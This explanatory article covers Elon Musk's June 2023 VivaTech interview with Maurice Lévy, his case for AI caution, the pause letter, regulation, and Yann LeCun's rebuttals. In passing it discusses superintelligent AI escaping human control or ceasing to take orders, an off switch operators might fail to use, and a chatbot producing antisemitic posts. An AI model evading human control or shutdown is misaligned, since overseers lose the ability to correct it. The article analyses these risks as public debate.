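# Elon Musk's Conversation with Maurice Lévy at VivaTech in Paris, June 2023

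## What was the VivaTech conversation, and why was Musk in Paris?

On 16 June 2023 Elon Musk took questions on stage at Viva Technology (VivaTech), a yearly technology fair in Paris. Maurice Lévy, the advertising executive who co-founded the fair, interviewed him in front of about 4,000 people. Musk talked mostly about his own companies. He also warned that a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, called for regulation, and explained why he had signed an open letter in March asking for a pause in AI development. Four weeks after the interview, he launched his own AI company, xAI.

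On stage, Musk used two terms for the AI that worried him, moving from one to the other within two sentences. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks a person can. "Digital superintelligence" was his phrase for AI far more intelligent than the smartest human. Neither existed in 2023. Companies did have large language models, AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, had been open to the public since November 2022.

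### The guest, the host and the fair

Musk, then 51, ran the electric car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He had also co-founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants, and in 2015 had helped found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. In October 2022 he bought the social network Twitter (now X) for $44 billion. According to *Elon Musk says ‘corrosive’ Twitter is improving for most users* (Berthelot, 2023), advertisers had begun to leave over the posts their ads might appear beside, and Musk had said in March that advertising revenue had halved since October. He had just hired Linda Yaccarino, a former advertising executive at NBCUniversal, as chief executive.

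Lévy came from advertising, and Twitter was losing advertising revenue. He joined the French advertising group Publicis in 1971 as its IT director, rose to run it, and by 2023 chaired its supervisory board. Publicis and the publisher of the financial newspaper *Les Echos* founded VivaTech in 2016, and the first edition drew 45,000 people. Lévy later told Ahmed (2026), in *I had to turn down President Obama*, that "not having a plan" had been the only way to launch it.

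The fair had grown much bigger by the time of Musk's visit. Guettier, Perreau and colleagues (2023), in *VivaTech, l’édition de tous les records*, reported 150,000 visitors between 14 and 17 June, against nearly 100,000 the year before. They were writing in *Les Echos*, whose publisher had an interest in the fair's success. The publisher's head, Pierre Louette, told them that people no longer had to go to the United States to discover European start-ups. An American celebrity on the programme helped to make that case, and VivaTech announced the booking as "breaking news" in a tweet on 8 June, which the Tunisian business magazine Managers (2023) reproduced.

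Before the event, Lévy told the broadcaster BFMTV that he could not pretend to be a journalist. "I'm not looking for a scoop," he said, adding that he was looking for an explanation and wanted to understand (Boyle, 2023, *Musk heads to France for Macron meeting*).

### What Macron wanted

French President Emmanuel Macron wanted a Tesla factory in France. He had received Musk at the Élysée Palace on 15 May, when about 200 business leaders were in the country for "Choose France", an investment summit at Versailles. Musk said then that Tesla would invest in France at some point, according to DW's *Macron urges Musk to 'choose France'* (2023). A month later, the French technology minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, spoke openly about the effort to secure a plant.

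France had rivals for Tesla's investment. Tesla's only European car factory was in Germany, and there were reports in Spain of a planned Tesla plant there. On Thursday 15 June, the day before the Paris talk, Musk met the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. The French news agency AFP called the Italian welcome a charm offensive in a dispatch published by the Malay Mail (2023).

Macron set out his agenda in public on 14 June, while walking around the fair. "We're going to talk about artificial intelligence, where he is involved," he said in Boyle's report, adding social networks and regulation. He also planned to bring up cars and batteries, to promote France and Europe as a place to invest. Social networks were a contentious subject because Musk had pulled Twitter out of the European Union's voluntary code against disinformation in late May, and Barrot had warned that platforms which repeatedly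 broke the new EU rules could face a ban. The Connexion's *Macron to meet Musk amid bid for Tesla to open new factory* covered this dispute alongside the effort to attract the factory.

Macron said beforehand that he would raise all of this, but much less is known about the meeting itself, on the 16th. Macron afterwards tweeted a photograph of the two of them with the words "Let's work together!" and the hashtag of his investment campaign. Business Insider's *Elon Musk and Bernard Arnault* (2023), citing Reuters, gave the Tesla factory as the subject of the meeting. Neither that article nor the AFP and Bloomberg reports of the day include anything the two men said to each other about AI. It may well have come up, but Macron's remark two days earlier shows only that he planned to raise it.

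Musk himself commented in an interview with the television channel France 2 on the sidelines of the fair. Agence Europe (2023) dates the broadcast to Monday 19 June. He would not confirm a factory but said Tesla would do important business in France. Benin Web TV's *«C’est un homme intelligent», Elon Musk avoue être un grand «fan»* (2023) transcribed the passage in which he called Macron an intelligent man and himself a fan.

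The European rules he spoke about were those of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms. Euronews' *Twitter will respect EU laws to combat disinformation, Elon Musk says* (2023) reports that he promised Twitter would obey the law but refused to go further than it required. When he said that there was less hate speech on the platform than before, the interviewer, Anne-Sophie Lapix, confronted him with figures that indicated the opposite. The article doesn't mention AI or the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which was then still in draft. His promise about Twitter is therefore little evidence of how he regarded European regulation of AI.

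### Macron's own AI policy

Macron had presented his AI policy at the fair two days before Musk's appearance. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From Viva Technology 2023* (2023) reported that France would add 500 million euros to the 1.5 billion it had already allocated. The 1.5 billion was part of a strategy that Macron had launched five years earlier, based on a report by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani.

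Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, a French start-up that had just raised 105 million euros, asked Macron how France and Europe meant to produce "champions", companies strong enough to compete with the American leaders. Mensch accepted that regulation was necessary, but he saw a strong risk that the rules under discussion in the European Parliament would hamper innovation. Macron's reply lasted 16 minutes. In the translation published in French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023), he said France was well placed in continental Europe, a little behind Britain, and far behind the United States and China, which were moving faster. He said his priority was "to do things at the same time", which *In The Spotlight* summarised as support for start-ups alongside new regulation.

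The week before, Macron met privately at the Élysée with researchers including Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, and Joëlle Barral of Google. Bloomberg's *Macron Polishes France’s AI Agenda in Meeting With Meta, Google* (2023) reported that they discussed France's place in the AI race and the harm and good that AI might do.

When Musk arrived in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron also favoured regulating AI, but he complained that France and Europe were moving too slowly on the technology. Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, reported that he wanted to "invest like crazy". Musk, by contrast, had signed a letter asking the leading laboratories to pause for six months.

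### Friday 16 June

Musk had lunch that day with Bernard Arnault, who controls the luxury group LVMH, at the Cheval Blanc, an LVMH hotel. Arnault's sons Antoine and Alexandre were there, and so was Musk's mother, Maye. Musk and Arnault were the two richest men in the world by Bloomberg's index, with $233 billion and $202 billion respectively. What they discussed is not public. Arnault was also connected to the fair, since LVMH owns *Les Echos*, and Antoine Arnault would be on stage that afternoon.

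Musk spoke in an auditorium with room for more than 4,000 people, according to Boyle. Some of the audience shouted "we love you Elon" as he came on stage. When asked for the secret of his drive, Musk answered "crystal meth" and then said he was joking.

At first, only Lévy questioned Musk. Three executives then joined them: Christel Heydemann, who runs the telecoms company Orange; Antoine Arnault, who is in charge of image and environment at LVMH; and Asmita Dubey, the head of digital at the cosmetics company L'Oréal. Audience members asked the last questions.

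The event gave Musk, as Twitter's owner, a chance to court advertisers. Lévy was an advertising man, and the audience included senior people from companies with large marketing budgets. Musk told them that almost all the advertisers were back or on their way back. He spent a good deal of the hour on advertising, but no report has him giving it as his reason for coming, and the stop in Rome suggests that Tesla's plans in Europe mattered at least as much.

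AI was clearly a minor subject in the hour-long conversation. The best guide to the order of subjects is Video Highlight's *Elon Musk delivers speech at VivaTech*, a machine-made summary of the Sky News video. It divides the talk into 32 headed segments, including four on AI as such and nine on Twitter. These counts are only a rough guide to the time spent on each subject, because the segments vary in length and have no timings. The AI count would also rise a little if it included Tesla's self-driving software.

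The talk began with Musk's motives for founding companies, then moved on to extraterrestrial life, his boyhood reading, the sale of PayPal, and the origins of Tesla and SpaceX, each of which he had given about a 10 per cent chance of success. Lévy then turned to AI and its regulation, and after that to Twitter. Musk joked about the purchase, asking, "If I'm so smart, why did I pay so much for Twitter?" He also claimed to have removed 90 per cent of "bots and scams" and 95 per cent of child-exploitation material from the platform.

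AI came up again when Antoine Arnault asked whether it threatened the advertising industry. His question led Musk to talk about humanoid robots and an "age of abundance", a phrase Kahn (2023) used in the headline *Elon Musk says A.I. will bring ‘an age of abundance’*. Later, after an exchange about Ukraine's use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, an audience member asked about the regulation of large language models.

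Near the end of the conversation, Musk said Neuralink would probably implant its device in a first patient, a person with paralysis, later that year. Reuters' *Musk expects brain chip start-up Neuralink to implant 'first case' this year* (2023) added that he had predicted imminent human trials at least four times since 2019. That record is relevant to his other forecasts at the event, including one that Tesla would soon solve self-driving.

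The mix of topics was different outside the auditorium. Kahn, who spent most of the week at the fair, found that generative AI, which produces text and images, was the hottest topic in the exhibition hall.

### How good is the record?

Video of the talk exists, and Reuters followed it by webcast, but no authoritative full transcript appears to have been published. Most printed quotations from the talk are a sentence or two that reporters chose on deadline.

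The Video Highlight summary is unreliable. It attributes several of Musk's answers about Twitter to Jack Dorsey, the company's co-founder, who was not on stage. Heydemann appears as "Crystal Edmonson" and L'Oréal as "Loyal". Tesla's Optimus robot appears as the "T800", the name of the killer machine in the *Terminator* films, perhaps because the software took a joke literally. The summary also omits Musk's remark about the pause letter, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", which Mollman (2023) quoted the next day in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*.

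Readers may also confuse the 2023 conversation with a later event. Musk returned to VivaTech by video link in May 2024 for an audience Q&A that Lévy again opened, as VivaTech's *BREAKING NEWS* (2024) announced. Clips and quotations from "Musk at VivaTech" can come from either year.

Even careful reporters quote Musk differently. In Berthelot's report for Bloomberg, he sees "a great danger" in digital superintelligence, while Reuters' *Elon Musk repeats call for artificial intelligence regulation* (2023) and the technology news site EM360Tech have "a real danger". The second version is more likely to be right, because EM360Tech's quotations keep Musk's false starts and so look like a transcription from the recording. France 2 dubbed its interview with Musk into French, so some of the published English sentences may be translations of a translation. For example, Euronews has "Twitter will obey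 the law", while Agence Europe has Twitter "committed to respecting it".

Most of these variants are harmless, but a few change the meaning. In AFP's version, Musk said that almost all advertisers had come back or had said they would. Bloomberg's version makes the weaker claim that almost all had said they were back or would be. Bloomberg also quotes Musk as calling AI the "most disruptive ever", while Business Insider's fuller quotation is "probably the most disruptive tech ever".

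## What did Musk say about superintelligence, and does his argument hold?

Musk never laid out his argument about superintelligence in one piece. He gave part of it when Lévy asked about AI, and the rest later, when Antoine Arnault asked about advertising. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the advantage that humans have over other creatures.
2. AI is coming that will be "way smarter than the smartest human".
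3. The most likely outcome is positive, "but that's not every possible outcome", and one of the others is a catastrophe.
4. People therefore "need to minimise the probability that something will go wrong".

The remark about humanity's advantage appears only in Video Highlight's error-prone summary, so its exact wording is uncertain. Mollman quotes the words about the smartest human, and EM360Tech has the fullest version of Musk's remarks about outcomes. Musk had made much the same case to CNBC a month earlier. InvestorPlace's *What Does Elon Musk Really Think About AI?* quotes him as seeing a "strong probability" that AI would make life much better. He hoped the chance of it destroying humanity was small, but said "it's not zero".

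In Paris, Musk did not explain why something smarter than people would endanger them, but he had offered an explanation in an earlier interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*. He said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others "into a very small habitat". Few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees are left, and they live in zoos or in narrow patches of jungle.

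The comparison makes the danger easy to picture, but it is weak as a prediction. Gorillas had no part in making humans, whereas people build AI systems, choose how to train them and can test them before release. Humans also wanted the land gorillas lived on, and it isn't obvious what people and AI systems would compete for. Still, the history of other primates supports the more modest point that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no ill will.

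### Why a good likeliest outcome can still call for caution

Predicting that AI will probably turn out well is consistent with asking for strong precautions, because the size of a possible loss matters as well as its probability. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss worth −1,000. A precaution would halve the chance of the loss, but its delay and expense would reduce the benefit to 90. The expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

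| | Benefit | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 90% chance of +100 | 10% chance of −1,000 | 90 − 100 = −10 |
| With the precaution | 95% chance of +90 | 5% chance of −1,000 | 85.5 − 50 = +35.5 |

The precaution is clearly worth taking, even though the good outcome is nine times as likely as the bad one without it. With these figures, it is worthwhile whenever the loss is worse than −90. Irreversibility strengthens the case, since nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.

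So Musk's conclusion follows from his premises only if the precaution lowers the risk enough. If it lowered the chance of loss from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, at the same cost, the expected value would fall to about −18, and doing nothing would be better. The reasoning is also easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any precaution against almost any risk. Anyone who uses it needs some evidence for the probability of the loss.

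Taken literally, "minimise" is too strong, because the surest way to minimise the risk from superintelligence is never to build it, which would also give up the benefit. Musk spoke of being "careful with creating" AGI, so he presumably meant reducing the risk as far as is reasonable while still building it.

Precaution also takes attention away from nearer problems. Mollman quotes Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI start-up Cohere, who that week called it "absurd" to spend all our time debating extinction by a superintelligent AGI. While Musk was speaking, Kahn was moderating a panel at the fair on which Claire Leibowicz, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, warned of a "liar's dividend", meaning that politicians and companies can dismiss true accusations as fakes once people know that AI can fake anything. That harm doesn't require superintelligence, and Musk's argument doesn't cover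 it, but a government can work on both problems.

Many business leaders shared his worry. At a Yale summit that week, 42 per cent of 119 chief executives said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The other 58 per cent said it could never happen. The poll measures opinion among people who mostly don't build AI, and "has the potential to" could mean almost any probability.

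### What Musk left out

Musk gave no probability of catastrophe in Paris, although he put the original chances of Tesla and SpaceX at about 10 per cent. Without one, it is hard to judge how much precaution is justified. In mid-2024 he said he generally agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who put the chance of "something terrible" at 10 to 20 per cent. Musk added that the glass was still "80 percent full", according to the Western Journal, a conservative American outlet. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had given him the same range, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), though this account is second-hand. Musk has not published a calculation behind the figure, so it is best read as a measure of how worried he is.

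He gave no date for superintelligence either. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", and smarter than all humans within five years (Fortune, 2024). *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, by Bersin, quotes him telling *The Economist* in July 2026 that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years". The two forecasts use slightly different measures, but both put superintelligence about five years away, though they were made more than two years apart.

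The most serious gap in Musk's argument is that he didn't explain how a superintelligence would cause harm. He has since offered two different explanations. In November 2023, in a conversation with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, he spoke of a "magic genie problem", saying that stories about genies that grant wishes usually end badly (Fortune, 2023). In such stories the genie obeys its owner, and the harm comes from what the owner asks for. His comments in the *Economist* interview imply instead that AI would stop taking orders. Returning to primates, he said he found it hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of humans and thought it unlikely that people would still be in control in ten years, according to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*.

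If AI is like a genie, developers need to get better at specifying what they want. But careful instructions are of little use if people are like the chimpanzees, and the AI must already care about people before it outgrows their control. Musk's remarks in Paris fit both accounts, so they are hard to refute or act on.

### Abundance, and the wish to see an apocalypse

Musk was hopeful for much of the time he spent on AI. He called it "probably the most disruptive technology ever" and talked about two products that Tesla was developing, self-driving cars and humanoid robots. He attributed the company's $816 billion market value more to these than to anything it sold at the time. According to Video Highlight's summary, he reasoned that a robotaxi would be about five times as useful as an ordinary car, so the prospect was worth a great deal even after discounting for the chance of failure. His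 argument about risk follows the same logic, that an uncertain outcome matters because so much depends on it.

Musk expected Tesla to solve self-driving "soon". In October 2026, LeCun said that still nobody had built a Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere without human help. Musk may have meant a less demanding standard, but full self-driving has not arrived.

Kahn reports that Musk hoped AI and robots would bring an "age of abundance" in which people could have whatever goods and services they wanted. Musk said it was unclear what an economy would mean with an unlimited supply of robot workers. The argument partly holds, because if machines can do all the work, including building more machines, labour no longer limits what people can produce. But land, energy and raw materials still would, and producing goods cheaply does not determine who gets them, so whoever owns the robots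 might keep most of the output.

Musk later answered the question of distribution with "universal high income". He used the phrase with Sunak and again at VivaTech in May 2024, where he said that in a benign scenario "probably none of us will have a job" (Fortune, 2024). The phrase describes a result but leaves out who would pay for it and how. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, said in 2026 that the idea did not hold up.

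Musk's oddest remark in Paris was that if there were "some sort of A.I. apocalypse", he would still want to be alive to see it, "and hopefully not cause it". The last words were a joke, but he evidently meant the rest, because he repeated it two years later. When his company xAI launched its chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative. "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen," he said, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

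The remark doesn't contradict Musk's call for caution, because a person can want to witness a disaster without being willing to let it happen. But it treats the end of humanity as a spectacle for one man with an unusual appetite for risk, when everyone else would bear the loss too.

*The Economist*'s editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pressed him on this in July 2026. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026) reports that she asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of exploding. He said yes, and added that if the risk was unavoidable, all anyone could do was make the bad outcome less likely. He also said he sometimes thought people should not press a "stop button" for AI even if one existed, because AI would most likely bring unprecedented abundance.

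This is a weaker position than the one he took in Paris, where he did not treat the most likely outcome as decisive. In the invented example, if stopping is worth zero, going ahead at a 10 per cent risk makes sense only if the loss is less than nine times as large as the benefit. At a 20 per cent risk, the limit is four times. Many people would put human extinction far beyond either limit. Musk's better defence is that no stop button exists, and he also said that he could not halt AI even if he wanted to.

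### LeCun's case against the alarm

Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, argued the opposite case at the same fair. ZDNET's *LLMs aren't even as smart as dogs, says Meta's AI chief scientist* reports two independent claims: that the language models of 2023 were less intelligent than a dog, and that "there is no correlation between being smart and wanting to take over".

LeCun based the comparison with dogs on the argument that language models could not understand the real world, because they learned only from text and most human knowledge has little to do with language. Even if he was right, this did not refute Musk's argument, which was about future systems. At a press event in Paris on 13 June, the day before the fair opened, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He and Musk disagreed about when this would happen and whether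 it would be dangerous.

The comparison with dogs no longer holds as an overall verdict on language models. AI systems now prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. LeCun concedes much of this. At VivaTech in 2026, he called language models superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In Seoul that October, he said they excelled at programming and mathematics, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports.

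LeCun still holds that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models. As evidence, he said in Seoul that no robot can do a new task without training, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) sets out a calculation he added in November 2026. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of about three bytes each, for a total of somewhat less than 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, for a total of about 115 terabytes, so a small child has seen at least as much data as the largest models have read.

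The arithmetic is correct, but it compares the amount of data, not its content. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while a page of text may contain the results of years of work. LeCun's conclusion also applies only to training on text alone, and the leading models now learn from images too. He also has a commercial stake, because he left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn to predict physical events, at his start-up AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards language models as a dead end. Even so, the weakness he points to in robots and cars is real, and it counts equally against Musk's timetables for abundance and for danger.

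The claim about domination is more important for Musk's argument, and advances in AI have not settled it. LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He is right that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to rule, but Musk's gorilla example involves no such wish. Humans destroyed gorilla habitat mostly to get farmland and timber, and a capable machine could likewise do great harm while pursuing some other goal.

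LeCun replied that AI could be controlled. Taylor quotes him as saying that it would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers did make jet engines very reliable, partly by studying the ones that failed, but nobody can learn that way from a failure that nobody survives. An off switch helps only if the operators notice the danger in time and are willing to use it.

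Nobody can yet test the claim on a machine far smarter than people, because none exists. Existing systems do show that developers can lose control of an AI's behaviour even when the AI has no ambition. The day before the Grok 4 launch, xAI was deleting antisemitic posts its chatbot had written. LeCun remains unworried. At VivaTech in 2026, he compared doomsday security scenarios to the spam and scams that came with email, which people learned to deal with, and he called blocking the technology as too dangerous "medieval" obscurantism.

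The two men now differ mainly on control. In 2023 LeCun said that machines smarter than people should be "controllable and basically subservient to humans". Musk told *The Economist* that it would be vanity to think he could control an AI much smarter than himself. He said the task was to give it the right values, so that it wants people to be happy and flourish.

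## What did Musk mean by a pause and by regulation?

In Paris, Musk proposed a pause and regulation as remedies for the danger he saw in superintelligence. The letter he had signed in March described the pause in some detail, but he said only a few sentences about regulation.

### The terms of the letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Companies could keep selling their existing systems and continue other research. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

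During those months, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit compliance. The protocols had to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial and much stricter than Musk's advice to be "careful". Developers would also help governments build up regulation. The letter's proposals included new authorities for AI, tracking of powerful systems and large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

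"More powerful than GPT-4" has no obvious measure. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used to train a model, with the pause applying above a threshold. The FAQs also conceded that the work on governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause was therefore a way to gain time and political attention, and most of the safety benefit would have had to come from what governments and companies did next.

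Musk did not write any of this. The institute's staff drafted the text with advice from experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories learned of it only when the institute invited them to sign. The organisers accepted that some signatories disagreed with parts of the text, so the list of measures is weak evidence of what Musk wanted.

### "For the record"

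Musk said in Paris that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause. Mollman quotes him as saying he signed because he wanted to say "for the record" that he thought there should be one. Reuters gave a different impression, reporting that he "reaffirmed" his view that AI development should pause. The Spanish news agency EFE, in a dispatch published by Diario de Los Andes, also quoted him as saying that we have to give ourselves a pause.

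These accounts are compatible, since a person can favour a pause and still expect nobody to agree to it. They may also all come from one sentence. Mollman quotes Musk as saying "I think we should pause", but Musk was describing what he had wanted to put on record in March. A reporter who noted only those words would have taken them as a new call for a pause. Together, the reports support the view that Musk still thought a pause was right and did not take back his signature, but they do not show that he was campaigning for one.

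### Why no laboratory wanted to pause alone

Mollman also cited three critics, who mostly doubted that a pause could work. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, told the American broadcaster NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the proposal "not plausibly implementable". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described it as "sort of a collective action problem" and supposed that it was meant to start a conversation.

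In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented scores below show how well two hypothetical laboratories, A and B, do. Higher scores are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A continues | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

1. If B pauses, A scores 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing, because it takes the lead.
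2. If B continues, A scores 1 by pausing, because it falls behind, and 2 by continuing.
3. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B.
4. Both continue and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had paused.

A promise to pause doesn't solve this, because each laboratory still gains by breaking it, but a penalty can. If an inspector catches any laboratory that continues and fines it 2 points, a laboratory whose rival pauses gets 2 points for continuing and 3 for pausing. A laboratory whose rival continues gets 0 for continuing and 1 for pausing. Both therefore pause. This is why the letter's demands for verification and a government moratorium make sense. Hinton objects that no American inspector can fine a laboratory in China.

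The first of the Future of Life Institute's two replies was that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. That holds only if the leaders are more than six months ahead and the pause ends after six months, but the signatories had asked for "at least" six months.

The institute's other reply was that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. This reply is better because it changes the scores. If continuing alone is dangerous for the laboratory that does it, the 4 in the table might fall to 2. Each laboratory then does best by doing whatever it expects its rival to do. A pause would not need a fine to hold, but each side would have to trust the other to pause.

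Pichai and the institute in effect disagreed about how much danger the laboratories saw for themselves. If the laboratories saw a lot, public statements by their leaders could have helped build trust. Musk's remark that he never expected agreement undermined trust instead, and he had registered his own AI company in the same month as the letter.

### The referee

Musk argued for regulation on the grounds that "advanced AI is a risk to the public" and that with any such risk "there needs to be some kind of referee, and that referee is the regulator". *Elon Musk Seeks Support Against Rules on Free Speech Online* has the fullest version of the quotation.

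The conclusion follows from the premises, but the general rule is too broad. Ladders and kitchen knives are also a risk to the public, and most countries deal with them through ordinary safety standards and the courts. The case for a specialised regulator that acts before any harm occurs is strongest when the harm would be very large, impossible to compensate, and borne by people who never agreed to the risk. The catastrophe Musk feared meets all three conditions, so he could have defended a narrower rule and reached the same conclusion.

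Musk's comparison with a referee suggests that he wanted an AI regulator to be independent of the companies and have power over them, since a referee doesn't play for either team and can stop the game. But referees enforce rules written by others, and Musk proposed none. AFP's report in the Malay Mail quotes his recommendation of "some strong regulation for AI" and adds that he made it "without specifying". A licence to train large models, a safety test before release and liability after an accident could all count as strong regulation, but their costs would differ greatly.

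Musk was slightly more specific when an audience member asked about large language models. According to Video Highlight's machine-made summary, he answered that there should be "regulatory insight" into them and any other form of AI. The summary may have the word wrong, but if he did say "insight", he was asking for less than oversight, because a regulator with insight can look at a system but can't necessarily forbid it. Either way, he seems to have wanted regulators to look at existing products as well as a future superintelligence.

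### No referee for Twitter

Right after Musk called for AI regulation, the interviewer asked whether regulating Twitter would be a good idea too. He answered with a flat "no", according to EFE's report in Diario de Los Andes.

Musk said that Twitter had been having "a corrosive effect on civil society", and that he bought it partly because he worried about its effect on civilisation. Anything that corrodes civil society is presumably a risk to the public. Twitter therefore also needed a referee under the rule he had just stated, and his two answers are inconsistent if we take him at his word.

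Musk defended his position when Christel Heydemann of Orange pressed him on moderation. He told her that the alternative to letting people say things was censorship, and that censors sooner or later turn on the people who called for them. A regulator of social media may end up deciding what people can say, which an inspector of dangerous AI systems need not do. Musk also accepted that each country's laws set the limits of free speech, so when he said "no" he was probably rejecting special rules for Twitter, not all law.

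Musk could consistently hold that governments should appoint a referee for catastrophic risks but not for speech. That position still has two difficulties. Language models produce speech, and Musk wanted regulators to look into them. His own remedy for offensive posts was to show them to fewer people, "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", which made the platform's owner its referee, an arrangement he had rejected for AI.

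His view of the EU's Digital Services Act also changed. In May 2022, a few weeks after he announced that he was buying Twitter, he said he agreed with it, according to *Elon Musk says he's 'exactly aligned' with Europe's new rules* (Meyer, 2022). By the time of the Paris talk he opposed it, according to *Elon Musk Seeks Support Against Rules on Free Speech Online*. In July 2025 he endorsed its repeal, according to *Musk sets sights on EU online censorship law* (2025), a press release by the legal campaign group ADF International. Musk liked the law better before it applied to a company he owned, which is a reason for caution about his support, in general terms, for AI regulation.

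### The rules Europe was writing

On 14 June, two days before Musk spoke, the European Parliament passed its version of the AI Act, a detailed set of draft rules. Kahn explained that companies developing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, would have to meet several transparency requirements and make sure their models complied with existing European law. They would not have to carry out the risk assessments that the draft required for some other kinds of AI.

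Kahn also described how that exemption came about, citing an investigation by *Time* magazine. OpenAI had lobbied against a proposal to classify such models automatically as "high risk" while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for regulation. A company can sincerely want rules and still oppose the ones that would burden it most, so we can learn little from its general support for regulation until there is a specific legal text for it to support or oppose.

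The EU adopted the final law in 2024, and it entered into force that August. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to the most powerful models, which the law identifies mainly by whether their training used more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. This is close to the measure the organisers of the pause letter had suggested.

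In July 2025 Musk's company xAI announced on X that it would sign only the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

Maurice Lévy, who had asked Musk about regulation in 2023, told Ahmed in May 2026 that common rules for the whole world were almost impossible, and that Europe was limiting itself while the United States and China moved ahead. He said Europe should "fill the gap before thinking about regulating", even if that meant some abuses. Otherwise, he said, it would depend on one of the two countries and become second-class.

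Lévy was describing the collective action problem again, this time between continents instead of laboratories. His argument is strongest against rules that slow research in Europe alone. It is weaker against the AI Act, which, as Kahn noted, applies to any company with customers in Europe, including American ones. Small firms may still find compliance harder than large ones, and most of Europe's AI companies are small by American standards. Lévy's comparison of the likely abuses with ordinary crimes such as drug dealing and fraud leaves out the kind of catastrophe Musk had described to him on stage.

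### From the Senate to Sacramento

Musk kept making the referee argument for the rest of 2023. On 13 September he joined more than 20 technology and civil society leaders at a closed meeting with American senators. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) cites a person in the room who said Musk had warned of risks to civilisation and of data centres big enough to be visible from space. He also told the senators to worry about "deeper AI" and not about self-driving cars. The distinction is reasonable, since self-driving cars don't threaten civilisation, but it also directed concern away from a product that Tesla was trying to sell.

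On 2 November, in a conversation that closed Britain's AI Safety Summit, Musk told Rishi Sunak that regulation "will be annoying, it's true", but that "having a referee is a good thing". Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*, also reported that Musk praised Sunak for inviting China and said that China was willing to take part in AI safety. This began to answer Hinton's objection. China and 27 other countries signed the summit's declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm but set up no inspectors.

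On 26 August 2024 Musk finally backed a specific bill, California's SB 1047, which the state legislature was about to vote on. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the model down. Musk posted on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should "probably" pass the bill, and added that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years.

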